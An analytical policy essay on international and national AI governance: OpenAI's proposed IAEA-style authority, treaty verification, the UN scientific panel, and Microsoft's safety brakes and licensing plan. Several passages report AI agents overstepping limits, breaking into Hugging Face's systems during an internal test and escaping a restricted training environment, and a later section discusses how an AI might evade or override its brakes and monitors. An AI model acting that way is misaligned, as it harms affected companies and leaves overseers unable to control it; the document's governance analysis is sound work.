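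The comparison with nuclear material becomes much weaker once training ends, because model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive small enough for a thief to pocket. An inspectorate could confirm that a developer still had its weights without learning whether anyone else had them too. Controlling chips would still help somewhat, because running a large model for millions of users takes many of them, but it would help much less against a small group that needed to run the model only a few times.

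Algorithmic progress steadily reduces the compute needed for a given AI capability, whereas the 8 kg threshold that the IAEA uses for plutonium does not shrink as research advances. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller datacentres, or governments would have to restrict some research as well as hardware.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accepted both consequences in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (which fit into two servers), and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The draft shows how intrusive a lasting agreement might have to be, and it is very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that open-source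 projects and smaller companies could carry on as before.

### Protecting secrets and enforcing the rules

A leak by an AI inspector could give away more than a leak by an IAEA inspector, because model weights are the finished product, while knowing what is in a nuclear storage room is not enough to make a bomb. Companies would also worry about leaks of their training methods, and governments about leaks of any military work done in the same buildings.

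*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined ways to oversee projects that use thousands of advanced chips while keeping the details confidential. It concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. One layer would use security features built into the chips, two would use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three would depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

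They also warned that many of these technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. This was still roughly true a year later. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. Sutskever and others added supporting comments.

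Better monitoring would not settle who enforces the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly requires inspections of states that lack nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-weapon states it recognizes are permanent members of the Security Council. An authority for superintelligence would most need to inspect the United States and China, which lead the field, and either country could veto Security Council sanctions against itself. This seems a more serious obstacle than the difference between chips and uranium, because engineering cannot remove it.

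Arms control between the superpowers may be a closer parallel. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles and sent inspectors to each other's sites. No higher body could punish a violation and either side could withdraw, but each complied because it wanted the other to. An AI agreement between the United States and China might work the same way if each could detect cheating before it fell too far behind to respond. Missiles take years to build and deploy, but the warning time could be much shorter if AI begins to speed up AI research.

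### Alternatives to an inspectorate

Two papers in the summer of 2023 offered more developed designs than OpenAI's. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divided the tasks that an international body might take on among four possible institutions. A commission of experts could establish what scientists agree on about AI's risks and opportunities. A governance organisation could set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership of governments and companies could give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint research project could work on safety.

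Separating these tasks is useful because they require different members and different amounts of trust. A panel of scientists can start work without China and the United States agreeing to any restriction, but a body that monitors compliance can do little unless both countries take part. Ho and colleagues also doubted that international standards could keep up with the technology, and recognized that states would need a reason to participate.

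Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) tried to supply that reason in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed that an international organisation certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. The organisation would check whether a country's AI rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Certified countries would then refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

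Civil aviation already works a little like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and national authorities can keep out airlines from countries whose oversight is poor. Applying this approach to AI would give a reluctant state a reason to join without relying on the Security Council. Foreign inspectors would also need to see less, because they would mainly be examining a regulator's work. But a government might have its own reasons for overlooking a national champion's violations, especially if the project had military value. Trager and colleagues confined their scheme to civilian AI, so a state could escape it by moving a dangerous project into its armed forces.

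The certification scheme depends on trade pressure, which works badly against the largest economies. A small country that lost access to chips and export markets would probably comply. It is much harder to imagine Europe refusing every American product made with AI somewhere in its supply chain.

### OpenAI renews the call in 2026

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, where he suggested an organisation similar to the IAEA to coordinate AI regulation, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that he also warned against centralising the technology, which is somewhat at odds with the joint government project he had suggested in 2023.

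Altman repeated the call in writing on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit*, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company had "long believed there should ultimately be an international organization" to coordinate the leading efforts and reduce catastrophic risk (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This is recognisably the 2023 idea of limiting growth, but without the yearly rate.

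OpenAI asked for less in its more detailed policy papers. Six days before that essay, it had published a plan for US law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In the essay, however, OpenAI wanted the world to be able to slow every frontier developer. The two positions are compatible if CAISI is only a first stage, and OpenAI did want it to take on new responsibilities over time. But in 2023 national rules were supposed to prepare for an authority that could restrict deployment, and the US plan omits that power.

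Internationally, OpenAI looked to the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. The network could develop common methods and eventually help governments judge whether others were keeping to agreed safeguards. In the same paper, OpenAI urged Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports. Tighter controls would give the United States something to offer in a negotiation, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered access to peaceful nuclear technology, but OpenAI recommended them to keep America's lead and did not propose such a trade.

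By September OpenAI had more reason to want outside rules, because two months earlier its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Lehane wrote on 9 September that OpenAI would promote compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published on 21 September, called on the United States to lead the work. The standards would cover progress towards AI that builds its own successors, human oversight of automated research, and the reporting of incidents.

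The standards would not bind anyone by themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that OpenAI specified they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write them into law. The company's examples were now aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority. This is close to the standard-setting body that Ho and colleagues described, but without the import bans that would give Trager's version some force. China was also missing from the list of countries whose safety institutes would form the base.

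Altman took the proposal to the UN Security Council two days later. According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), he asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and said that companies should not train models without a strong case that people could keep control of them. Requiring that case before training would go further than anything in the written proposal. Altman also repeated his promise that OpenAI would slow down unilaterally. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

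The closest successor to the 2023 growth cap came on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (quoted in Downes, 2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The 2023 proposal limited how much capability could grow in a year, whereas this one sets a ceiling that developers can raise when safety methods or human abilities improve.

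This time OpenAI also suggested a unit of measurement, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and gives one number for any language model. It is a less certain guide to danger, because a developer can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to better tools, without changing how well the underlying model predicts text. Developers would also have to agree on a secret set of test passages, since a model that had seen them in training would score too well.

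In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought the proposal amounted to having no limits. That is a little harsh, since requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards could stop one that had none. But somebody has to decide whether the demonstration is good enough, and in 2023 OpenAI had at least proposed an authority to do so.

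OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expected the company to struggle to slow AI down at all, and to find it even harder to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

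### What the United Nations has set up

The UN has created a scientific panel and a forum for discussion. A General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025 established the panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from all regions of the world. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote Ho's paper, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel closely resembles the expert commission in that paper, and it assesses evidence for governments but does not regulate.

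The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A few days later, governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day event that Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) had previewed. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific independence and political support, and decline without them.

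The UN Scientific Panel on AI's first study of a particular event was about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents, and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

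The agents escaped during a test inside the company, before any release, so a regulator that examined models only at deployment would have acted too late. The authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have inspected the project and set its level of security. The UN panel could study the breach afterwards, but it has no right to enter a laboratory.

The US government opposes giving any UN body such a right. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Altman spoke at the Security Council, that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, ABC News reported. But the United States endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) took this as a sign that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while resisting formal global institutions.

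The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions a possible hotline between the two governments. Any inspectorate would need the consent of these two states most, but they would use such a channel to report incidents after they happened, and neither would have to open a datacentre to the other.

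## Microsoft's five-point blueprint and its safety brakes for critical infrastructure

Unlike OpenAI's post on superintelligence, Microsoft's *Governing AI* was mostly concerned with AI that companies were already selling or soon would be. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, introduced a plan with five points:

1. Adopt and build on the government's existing frameworks for AI safety.
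2. Require safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.
3. Write separate rules for each layer of the technology, including licences for highly capable models and the datacentres that run them.
4. Make AI more transparent, and give academics and non-profit groups access to it.
5. Form partnerships between government and business to deal with the social problems that AI brings.

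### Procurement, transparency and partnerships

Microsoft wanted to start with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It suggested that the president make the framework a condition of some federal contracts by executive order. Suppliers of AI that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services would have to attest that they had implemented it to a minimum level. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and few large software companies would want to lose the government as a customer. The weakness is that suppliers would vouch for themselves. A month later, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith suggested a stricter version to the European Union, in which public bodies buying high-risk AI could require third-party audits.

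To make AI more transparent, Microsoft promised an annual report on how it manages the risks of its own systems. It also supported a national registry where the public could look up high-risk AI systems, see where they were in use and read what their operators had done to make them safe. Amsterdam already had a register of this kind. Hadfield's registry, by contrast, was meant for officials. A public entry for a system that controls a power grid would need care, because details of its safeguards could help an attacker. Microsoft also wanted labels on some AI-generated content and publicly funded computing power for university researchers.

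The partnerships Microsoft proposed would be voluntary. It modeled them on two earlier efforts: the Christchurch Call, which governments and technology companies signed in 2019 after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in New Zealand, and the help that technology companies gave Ukraine against Russian cyberattacks. Microsoft hoped for similar cooperation against deepfakes, starting with an existing technical standard for recording where an image or video came from.

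### How the safety brakes would work

Microsoft wanted AI systems that control critical infrastructure to have safety brakes, an idea it took from lifts. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable holding up his lift in front of a crowd in New York, and a brake caught the car. Governments later required brakes in lifts and school buses, and circuit breakers in buildings. Under Microsoft's proposal, an AI system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate" if it behaves in unintended ways.

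The government would first define which systems needed brakes. Developers would then have to build the brakes into those systems, and infrastructure operators would have to test and monitor them. Operators could run the systems only on licensed AI infrastructure, usually a datacentre whose owner has shown that it can step in if the software brakes fail.

Microsoft was inconsistent about who should build the brakes. Smith's foreword assigned the job to operators, but the detailed proposal assigned it to developers. *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), his September testimony to a Senate subcommittee, again gave it to developers and made operators responsible for proving they could use the brakes. This division makes more sense, because a power company can't redesign the model it buys, and the developer isn't in the control room to use the brakes when something goes wrong.

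### A power grid and a chatbot

A hypothetical utility runs a regional grid with demand of 10,000 megawatts (MW). Every five minutes, an AI system forecasts demand and sends each power station an output target. Supply has to match demand almost exactly at all times, so the utility keeps another 500 MW in reserve that can respond automatically within seconds or minutes. The utility also has a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions.

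Microsoft suggested four criteria for deciding whether a system needs a safety brake. It joined them with "and", so a system would presumably have to meet all four.

| Criterion | System that dispatches power | Customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Its decisions affect a large network | Yes, it directs every power station | No, it answers one customer at a time |
| It handles physical inputs and outputs | Yes, it reads meters and controls generators | No, it exchanges text |
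| It is at least partly autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| It could cause large-scale harm | Yes, a regional blackout | No, at worst some wrong advice |

The dispatch system meets all four criteria and the chatbot meets only one. Microsoft gave customer-service agents as an example of low-risk AI that wouldn't need the same safeguards, even in a critical industry.

The exemption would have to depend on what the chatbot can do, which could change. Suppose the utility lets it adjust the air conditioning of 200,000 customers who signed up for cheaper electricity. If each unit draws 3 kilowatts, switching them all on together would add 600 MW of demand, more than the reserve. The chatbot would then meet every criterion, although the utility might still think of it as a customer-service tool. A regulator would need to be told about new connections as well as new systems.

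Smith's Senate testimony introduced another gap by suggesting that regulators focus, at least at first, on "highly capable" AI systems that met the four criteria. If "highly capable" meant the same as in Microsoft's licensing plan, the rule could miss the systems that most need a brake. A program that dispatches power, for example, could be small and specialised, with none of GPT-4's general abilities, and still black out a region.

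Once the government decided the dispatch system was covered, its developer would have to build the brake. The brake might be a separate monitor that checks each instruction before it reaches a power station and rejects any that would overload a transmission line or use up the reserve. After several rejections in a row, the monitor would disconnect the AI system from the grid and alert the control room.

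The utility would test all this on a simulated grid before connecting the system to real power stations, and would keep testing it afterwards. Microsoft wanted the tests to cover the specific job a model would do. A model that had passed tests for forecasting, for example, would need new ones before it could send instructions to generators. The utility would then have to run the system in a licensed datacentre. None of these duties would apply to the chatbot, though the utility would still have to obey consumer protection law.

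### Why the datacentre is a second brake

A safety brake inside an AI application may fail for the same reason as the application. A faulty software update could damage both, or an attacker who took over an application that dispatches electricity could switch off its brake. Datacentre staff could still suspend the machines running the application or cut their connection to the power stations.

The benefit of having two brakes depends on how independent they are. If each fails once in 100 emergencies and the failures are unrelated, both will fail once in 10,000. But if a tenth of the first brake's failures have a cause that also disables the second, such as a stolen administrator's password, both will fail about once in 900. Microsoft said a utility could build its own infrastructure and apply for a licence. The utility would then not depend on a cloud company, but the same staff and passwords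 might control both brakes.

A datacentre company that is separate from the utility can see that its machines are busy but not that a transmission line in another state is about to overload, so somebody has to tell it to act. Microsoft expected the utility, the datacentre and regulators to coordinate closely, but did not specify who could give the order or whether the datacentre could act without one. If it could, a mistaken employee or a hacker at the datacentre might also be able to disconnect a dispatch system that was working properly.

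Datacentres can also be a source of risk. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, warns that moving industrial control systems to the cloud can add delays and new openings for attackers. It advises operators to ask whether a product can work on their own premises without a constant connection to the supplier. Microsoft, which sells cloud services, would have stood to gain if small utilities could not afford their own licences, although its proposal did not require them to use a large provider.

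A government could not easily stop an AI system itself by cutting off the datacentre's electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. In two recent events, datacentres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper suggested that a court order was the most realistic route if the companies involved refused to act. It also criticised current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to do it. Microsoft's licence would help with this, because it would require a datacentre to build in a means of intervening before hosting the system.

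### What it means to disengage

Unlike a lift, a power grid can't be made safe by stopping it. Suppose the brake disconnects the dispatch system early in the evening, when demand is rising by 40 MW a minute, and every power station keeps following its last instruction. A 500 MW reserve would run out in twelve or thirteen minutes. The grid's frequency would then fall until automatic switches started disconnecting customers to save the rest of the network.

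To disengage the AI safely, the utility therefore has to hand control to something else. The obvious candidate is the conventional software that utilities used before AI, running alongside the new system so that it can take over within seconds. Running the grid this way for an evening might cost more, but the power would stay on. CISA recommends that every process that uses AI be able to go back to "traditional automation or manual" control, and that operators decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch.

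Microsoft's proposal allows for such a handover but doesn't explicitly require one. It compares AI with aircraft as well as lifts, and notes that collision-avoidance systems leave safety-critical decisions to pilots. The aircraft is the better comparison for AI that controls a grid, because switching off an autopilot is safe only if someone can fly the plane.

A backup also becomes harder to maintain as the AI improves. A utility might use AI to coordinate tens of thousands of home batteries and solar panels, which its old software was not designed to handle. It would have to keep updating the old software for emergencies that might never come, or keep enough ordinary power stations available to manage without the batteries. Either would use up part of the savings that made AI attractive.

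The last resort is the control-room staff, who can telephone power stations, call on reserves and, if necessary, cut off neighbourhoods in turn. They could not calculate the best output for 200 power stations every five minutes by hand. American grid operators must already employ certified staff and have a plan for losing their main control centre, so a brake for AI could build on existing requirements.

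But people who rarely run a system themselves get worse at running it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends training them to check its output against other sensors. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI gradually to replace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time. A rule on safety brakes would probably need to specify how many trained people must be on duty and how often they must practise, but Microsoft's blueprint specified neither.

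False alarms could make these people less likely to use the brake. Dispatching power every five minutes produces about 105,000 rounds of instructions a year. If the monitor wrongly flags one round in a thousand, it will raise about 105 false alarms a year, or two a week. If the AI system misbehaves twice in that year and the monitor catches it both times, fewer than 2% of the alarms will be genuine, and staff may well start to ignore them. If the brake instead acts automatically, the utility will have to switch to its backup twice a week for no reason, and each switch carries some risk.

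### What a utility could prove

Microsoft wrote that it "should be provable" that people can stay in control of the system at all times. It would be hard to meet this standard through testing alone. A utility would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a brake fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, which would take about 58 years at one test a week. Simulations can run much faster, but then the result depends on whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

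Engineers can't at present prove mathematically that a large neural network will always give sensible instructions, but the monitor can be a simpler, ordinary program with a few fixed rules. They may be able to prove that it never passes on an instruction that breaks one of those rules, whatever the AI system sends. NIST is interested in this kind of design. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for new NIST guidance, lists fail-safe controllers that behave predictably and AI systems with performance guarantees that others can verify.

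Such a proof covers only the dangers that the engineers thought to write down. Without a rule against it, the AI system could drain the grid's batteries during the afternoon through small instructions, each within the limits, and leave the grid short of power at seven in the evening. CISA also warns that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can grow before operators notice them. Operators might then have a working switch but not know they should use it.

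A regulator would therefore do better to ask for proof only that staff can always disconnect the AI system and that the backup will then take over within a fixed time. A utility could demonstrate this fairly convincingly, and it would be valuable, although it would guarantee less than control "at all times".

### Could an AI system override its brakes?

Microsoft also considered whether an AI more capable than people might predict their actions and work around the brakes. It cited tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which had concluded that neither model was capable enough to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. Microsoft acknowledged that this finding applied only to the models of the day, and called for more research and testing.

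Published assessments of 2026 models, among them the UN panel's study of the Hugging Face break-in, no longer support this reassurance.

The brakes could still work, but their design can't rely on the AI being too weak to interfere with them. The monitor and the switch should run on separate machines that the AI system cannot change. For AI that only gives advice, CISA recommends sending it data from the control network without giving it lasting access to that network. A dispatch system has to send something back, but that can be a list of numbers, one for each power station, and the monitor can check every number.

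A general-purpose agent that can write programs and log in to other computers would be much harder to contain. If the agent copied itself elsewhere, suspending the machines in one datacentre would not stop it. A utility could avoid much of this danger by using a specialised program for dispatch. CISA similarly advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial systems.

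### Rules and guidance since 2023

Smith told the Senate in September 2023 that relatively few AI systems yet had enough control over critical infrastructure to need safety brakes, but that Congress should start writing the rules anyway. By December 2026, according to Pendleton and his colleagues, AI was becoming essential to managing the American energy grid but still had few guardrails.

Montana nearly required a safety brake in 2025. As introduced that January, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have had to consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause and have a tested plan for running the facility without AI. These requirements were close to what Microsoft wanted from operators, but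 dealt more directly with the danger of a sudden shutdown.

The Montana Legislature removed all of these requirements before passing the bill, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The final law requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers the NIST framework or a similar standard. The operator can write the policy after the AI system is running, or use a plan prepared under federal requirements instead. The act does not require the operator to submit the policy to anyone, and it sets no penalty for failing to write one. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening of the rules, which seems to understate how much the legislature removed.

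Even this duty might not cover the dispatch system. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define. Other laws have used the phrase for decisions about individual people, such as whether to give someone a job or a loan. The act's main purpose is to limit how far government can restrict the private use of computers. The original text listed the ability to shut down AI in critical facilities among the interests that could justify a restriction, but the final text replaced it with a risk management policy.

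The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer to a binding version of Microsoft's idea. Its rules for high-risk systems require human oversight that includes a stop button or similar procedure, and stopping must leave the system in a safe state. That condition matters because halting a power grid, unlike halting a lift, can itself be dangerous. But in electricity supply, the high-risk category covers "safety components", which the act distinguishes from systems that the infrastructure needs in order to function, so an AI system that dispatches power could fall outside it. In June 2023, while the act was still being negotiated, Smith urged the G7 countries to include safety brakes in a voluntary code without waiting for the act.

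In the United States, the closest federal equivalents are voluntary. CISA's guidance of December 2025 covers most of what Microsoft wanted from operators, including tests before deployment, monitoring and a way to bypass the AI. It also advises operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision. NIST's new guidance would also be voluntary, and it was still a concept note in April 2026. The government does not license datacentres to run AI for the grid either. The Energy Department published advice on cloud security for energy companies on 1 December 2026, and Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) describes that advice as "entirely voluntary".

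Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a different kind of brake in the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down models that endangered human life or the economy. Its trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

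The bill's shutdown order would apply to the companies that develop AI, whereas Microsoft's brake would sit in the system that runs the grid. If several utilities had built their dispatch systems on the same model, an order to its developer could disconnect all of them at once, including those where nothing had gone wrong. Each utility would then have only minutes to switch to a backup, which no federal rule written for AI requires it to have.

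## Microsoft's plan to license models and datacentres

The third point of Microsoft's blueprint proposed that the government license the most capable AI models and the datacentres that run them. This would give licensed datacentres a much larger role than acting as a second brake on a power grid. Microsoft endorsed the licensing regime that Altman had called for nine days earlier and supported a new regulator to run it. It also gave more detail than he had at the hearing about which companies besides the model's developer the law should cover.

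### What each layer would owe

Microsoft described AI as a stack of five layers, each relying on the one beneath: applications, the APIs through which applications reach a model, the model itself, software that speeds up training, and the datacentre. It proposed rules for three of these layers.

| Layer | Example | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Application | ChatGPT, or a bank's lending software | Compliance with existing law |
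| Highly capable model | GPT-4 | A licence, with tests before release and monitoring afterwards |
| Datacentre | Microsoft's site in Iowa | A licence, with duties to protect models and check on customers |

A bank that uses AI to assess mortgage applications works at the top layer. American law already forbids it to discriminate by race or gender, and Microsoft thought that in many such areas the law needed enforcing rather than rewriting. It wrote that nobody was proposing to let people defend themselves in court by saying "a machine made me do it". Often only the company that runs an application can test its effects on real people, since the same model may assess loans in one place and write advertisements in another. Existing regulators would keep their responsibilities. The FDA, for instance, would still evaluate a drug company's use of AI in clinical trials. But these regulators would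 have to hire AI experts.

Microsoft wanted new law for the two lower layers, models and datacentres. OpenAI had developed GPT-4 at a datacentre near Des Moines, Iowa, which Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use and equipped with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. The finished model ran on less specialised machines in several countries. A regulator could therefore monitor the training of such a model at a single site, but would have to monitor its use across many sites, some of them abroad.

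Dividing duties by layer works best when a different company runs each layer and can fix its own mistakes. Microsoft, however, worked at several layers. It owned the datacentre, sold access to GPT-4 through an API and built Bing Chat on the model. A bank using the model would be liable for discrimination caused by a flaw in it, even though the bank could not retrain it. Microsoft acknowledged that companies often share responsibility, but offered no rule for dividing it.

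### How a developer would get a model licence

Microsoft listed the likely requirements for a licence roughly in the order that a developer would meet them:

1. Notify the regulator before a large training run.
2. Assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities.
3. Have internal and external experts test the model extensively before release.
4. Pass several checkpoints along the way.
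5. Release the model only as widely as the remaining risk allows.
6. Monitor it after release, to make sure that its safeguards work and that people remain in control.

Microsoft did not define the checkpoints. They could be tests of the partly trained model at set intervals. If the regulator objects a quarter of the way through an $80 million training run, the developer loses $20 million instead of the full amount. But early tests could wrongly suggest that a model is safe, because some abilities may appear only later in training.

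Microsoft wanted the regulator to base the fifth step partly on how well users, officials and others could manage the remaining risk. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws might be released first to the companies that maintain operating systems, and to everyone else once those companies had fixed the worst flaws.

A chart in the blueprint went further and proposed licensing deployment "for permitted uses". Approving each use is practical for a medicine, which treats a few diseases, but no regulator could do it for a model with thousands of uses. Smith asked senators that September to suppose that GPT-4 could do 10,000 things well. A list of forbidden uses would be much shorter, but it would allow any harmful use that nobody had thought of.

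It was also unclear whether a company would need permission to train a model. The blueprint's text refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" one. In its chart, the entry for models mentions only a licence for deployment, but the entry for datacentres also mentions one for training. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Smith about this at a hearing on 12 September 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record. Smith replied that "mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy", perhaps with a duty to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. Other industries would call this a registration requirement for training and a licensing requirement for release.

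Smith compared this with aviation. Boeing can build a new aircraft, but the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify that it is safe before an airline can fly it. He thought shared industry standards, national regulation and some international coordination could make a similar system work for AI without letting the government "slow everything down".

Aviation also shows how licensing can fail. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, brought up the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines around the world had looked to the United States to approve its redesign. The redesign followed two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had left much of the work of certifying the original plane to Boeing's own employees. A new AI agency would probably be short of experts too, and Microsoft was offering to help governments define the threshold and the licence requirements.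 Officials would need that help, but also enough knowledge of their own to reject it.

### Which models would count as highly capable

Microsoft wanted the government to require licenses for only a small number of frontier models. Most AI models do one specific job, such as translating text, and Smith told the Senate that these needed no new legislation.

To identify the few models that would need a licence, Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order". It described compute as a workable but imperfect measure, which better algorithms would soon undermine. Altman had also said he would prefer a capability threshold. Microsoft added the idea of using one and then the other, so that the regulator could begin work before anyone had agreed on how to measure dangerous abilities. The blueprint set no deadline for the change,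 and companies that had planned their models around the compute threshold might well resist it.

Microsoft's capability threshold would have covered both models with high ability in areas that matter for safety and security and models that represented "new breakthroughs that we need to better understand before proceeding further". A model that suddenly became much better at mathematics might therefore need a licence even if nobody could name a danger. This caution had some basis, since Microsoft admitted that it had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users. But "breakthrough" is a vague word that would give the regulator a great deal of discretion.

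Ossoff asked whether the rules should cover the most powerful models at a given moment or every model above a fixed level. If the law covered only the five most powerful models, a dangerous one would no longer be regulated once five others overtook it. A fixed level would keep that model regulated but would also cover more and more developers over time.

Smith called this one of the critical questions. He gave the example of an academic who builds an open-source model that does only four things well and needs fewer chips and less data than GPT-4. If the model could help create a virus that would spread around the world, he said, it would also need safety controls. That is hard to deny, but such a model would fall below any compute threshold designed for GPT-4's successors, and its developer might be a university laboratory with no compliance department.

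### The datacentre licence

Microsoft did not expect a model licence to enforce itself. Highly capable models need a great deal of computing power, so it proposed to license the operators of the datacentres too, much as governments license telecommunications networks. To qualify, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complied with export controls. It would then have continuing duties:

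- protect highly capable models from attack, and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator;
- in sensitive cases, find out who is using a model;
- help to enforce export controls;
- be able to intervene if AI that runs critical infrastructure goes wrong.

Microsoft also raised the possibility that operators would report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. This would help to catch a developer that had not applied for a licence, and it need not reveal much about the customer's work. For example, an operator that rents out 10,000 chips, each capable of a thousand trillion operations a second, for 60 days can calculate without opening the customer's files that the customer used at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

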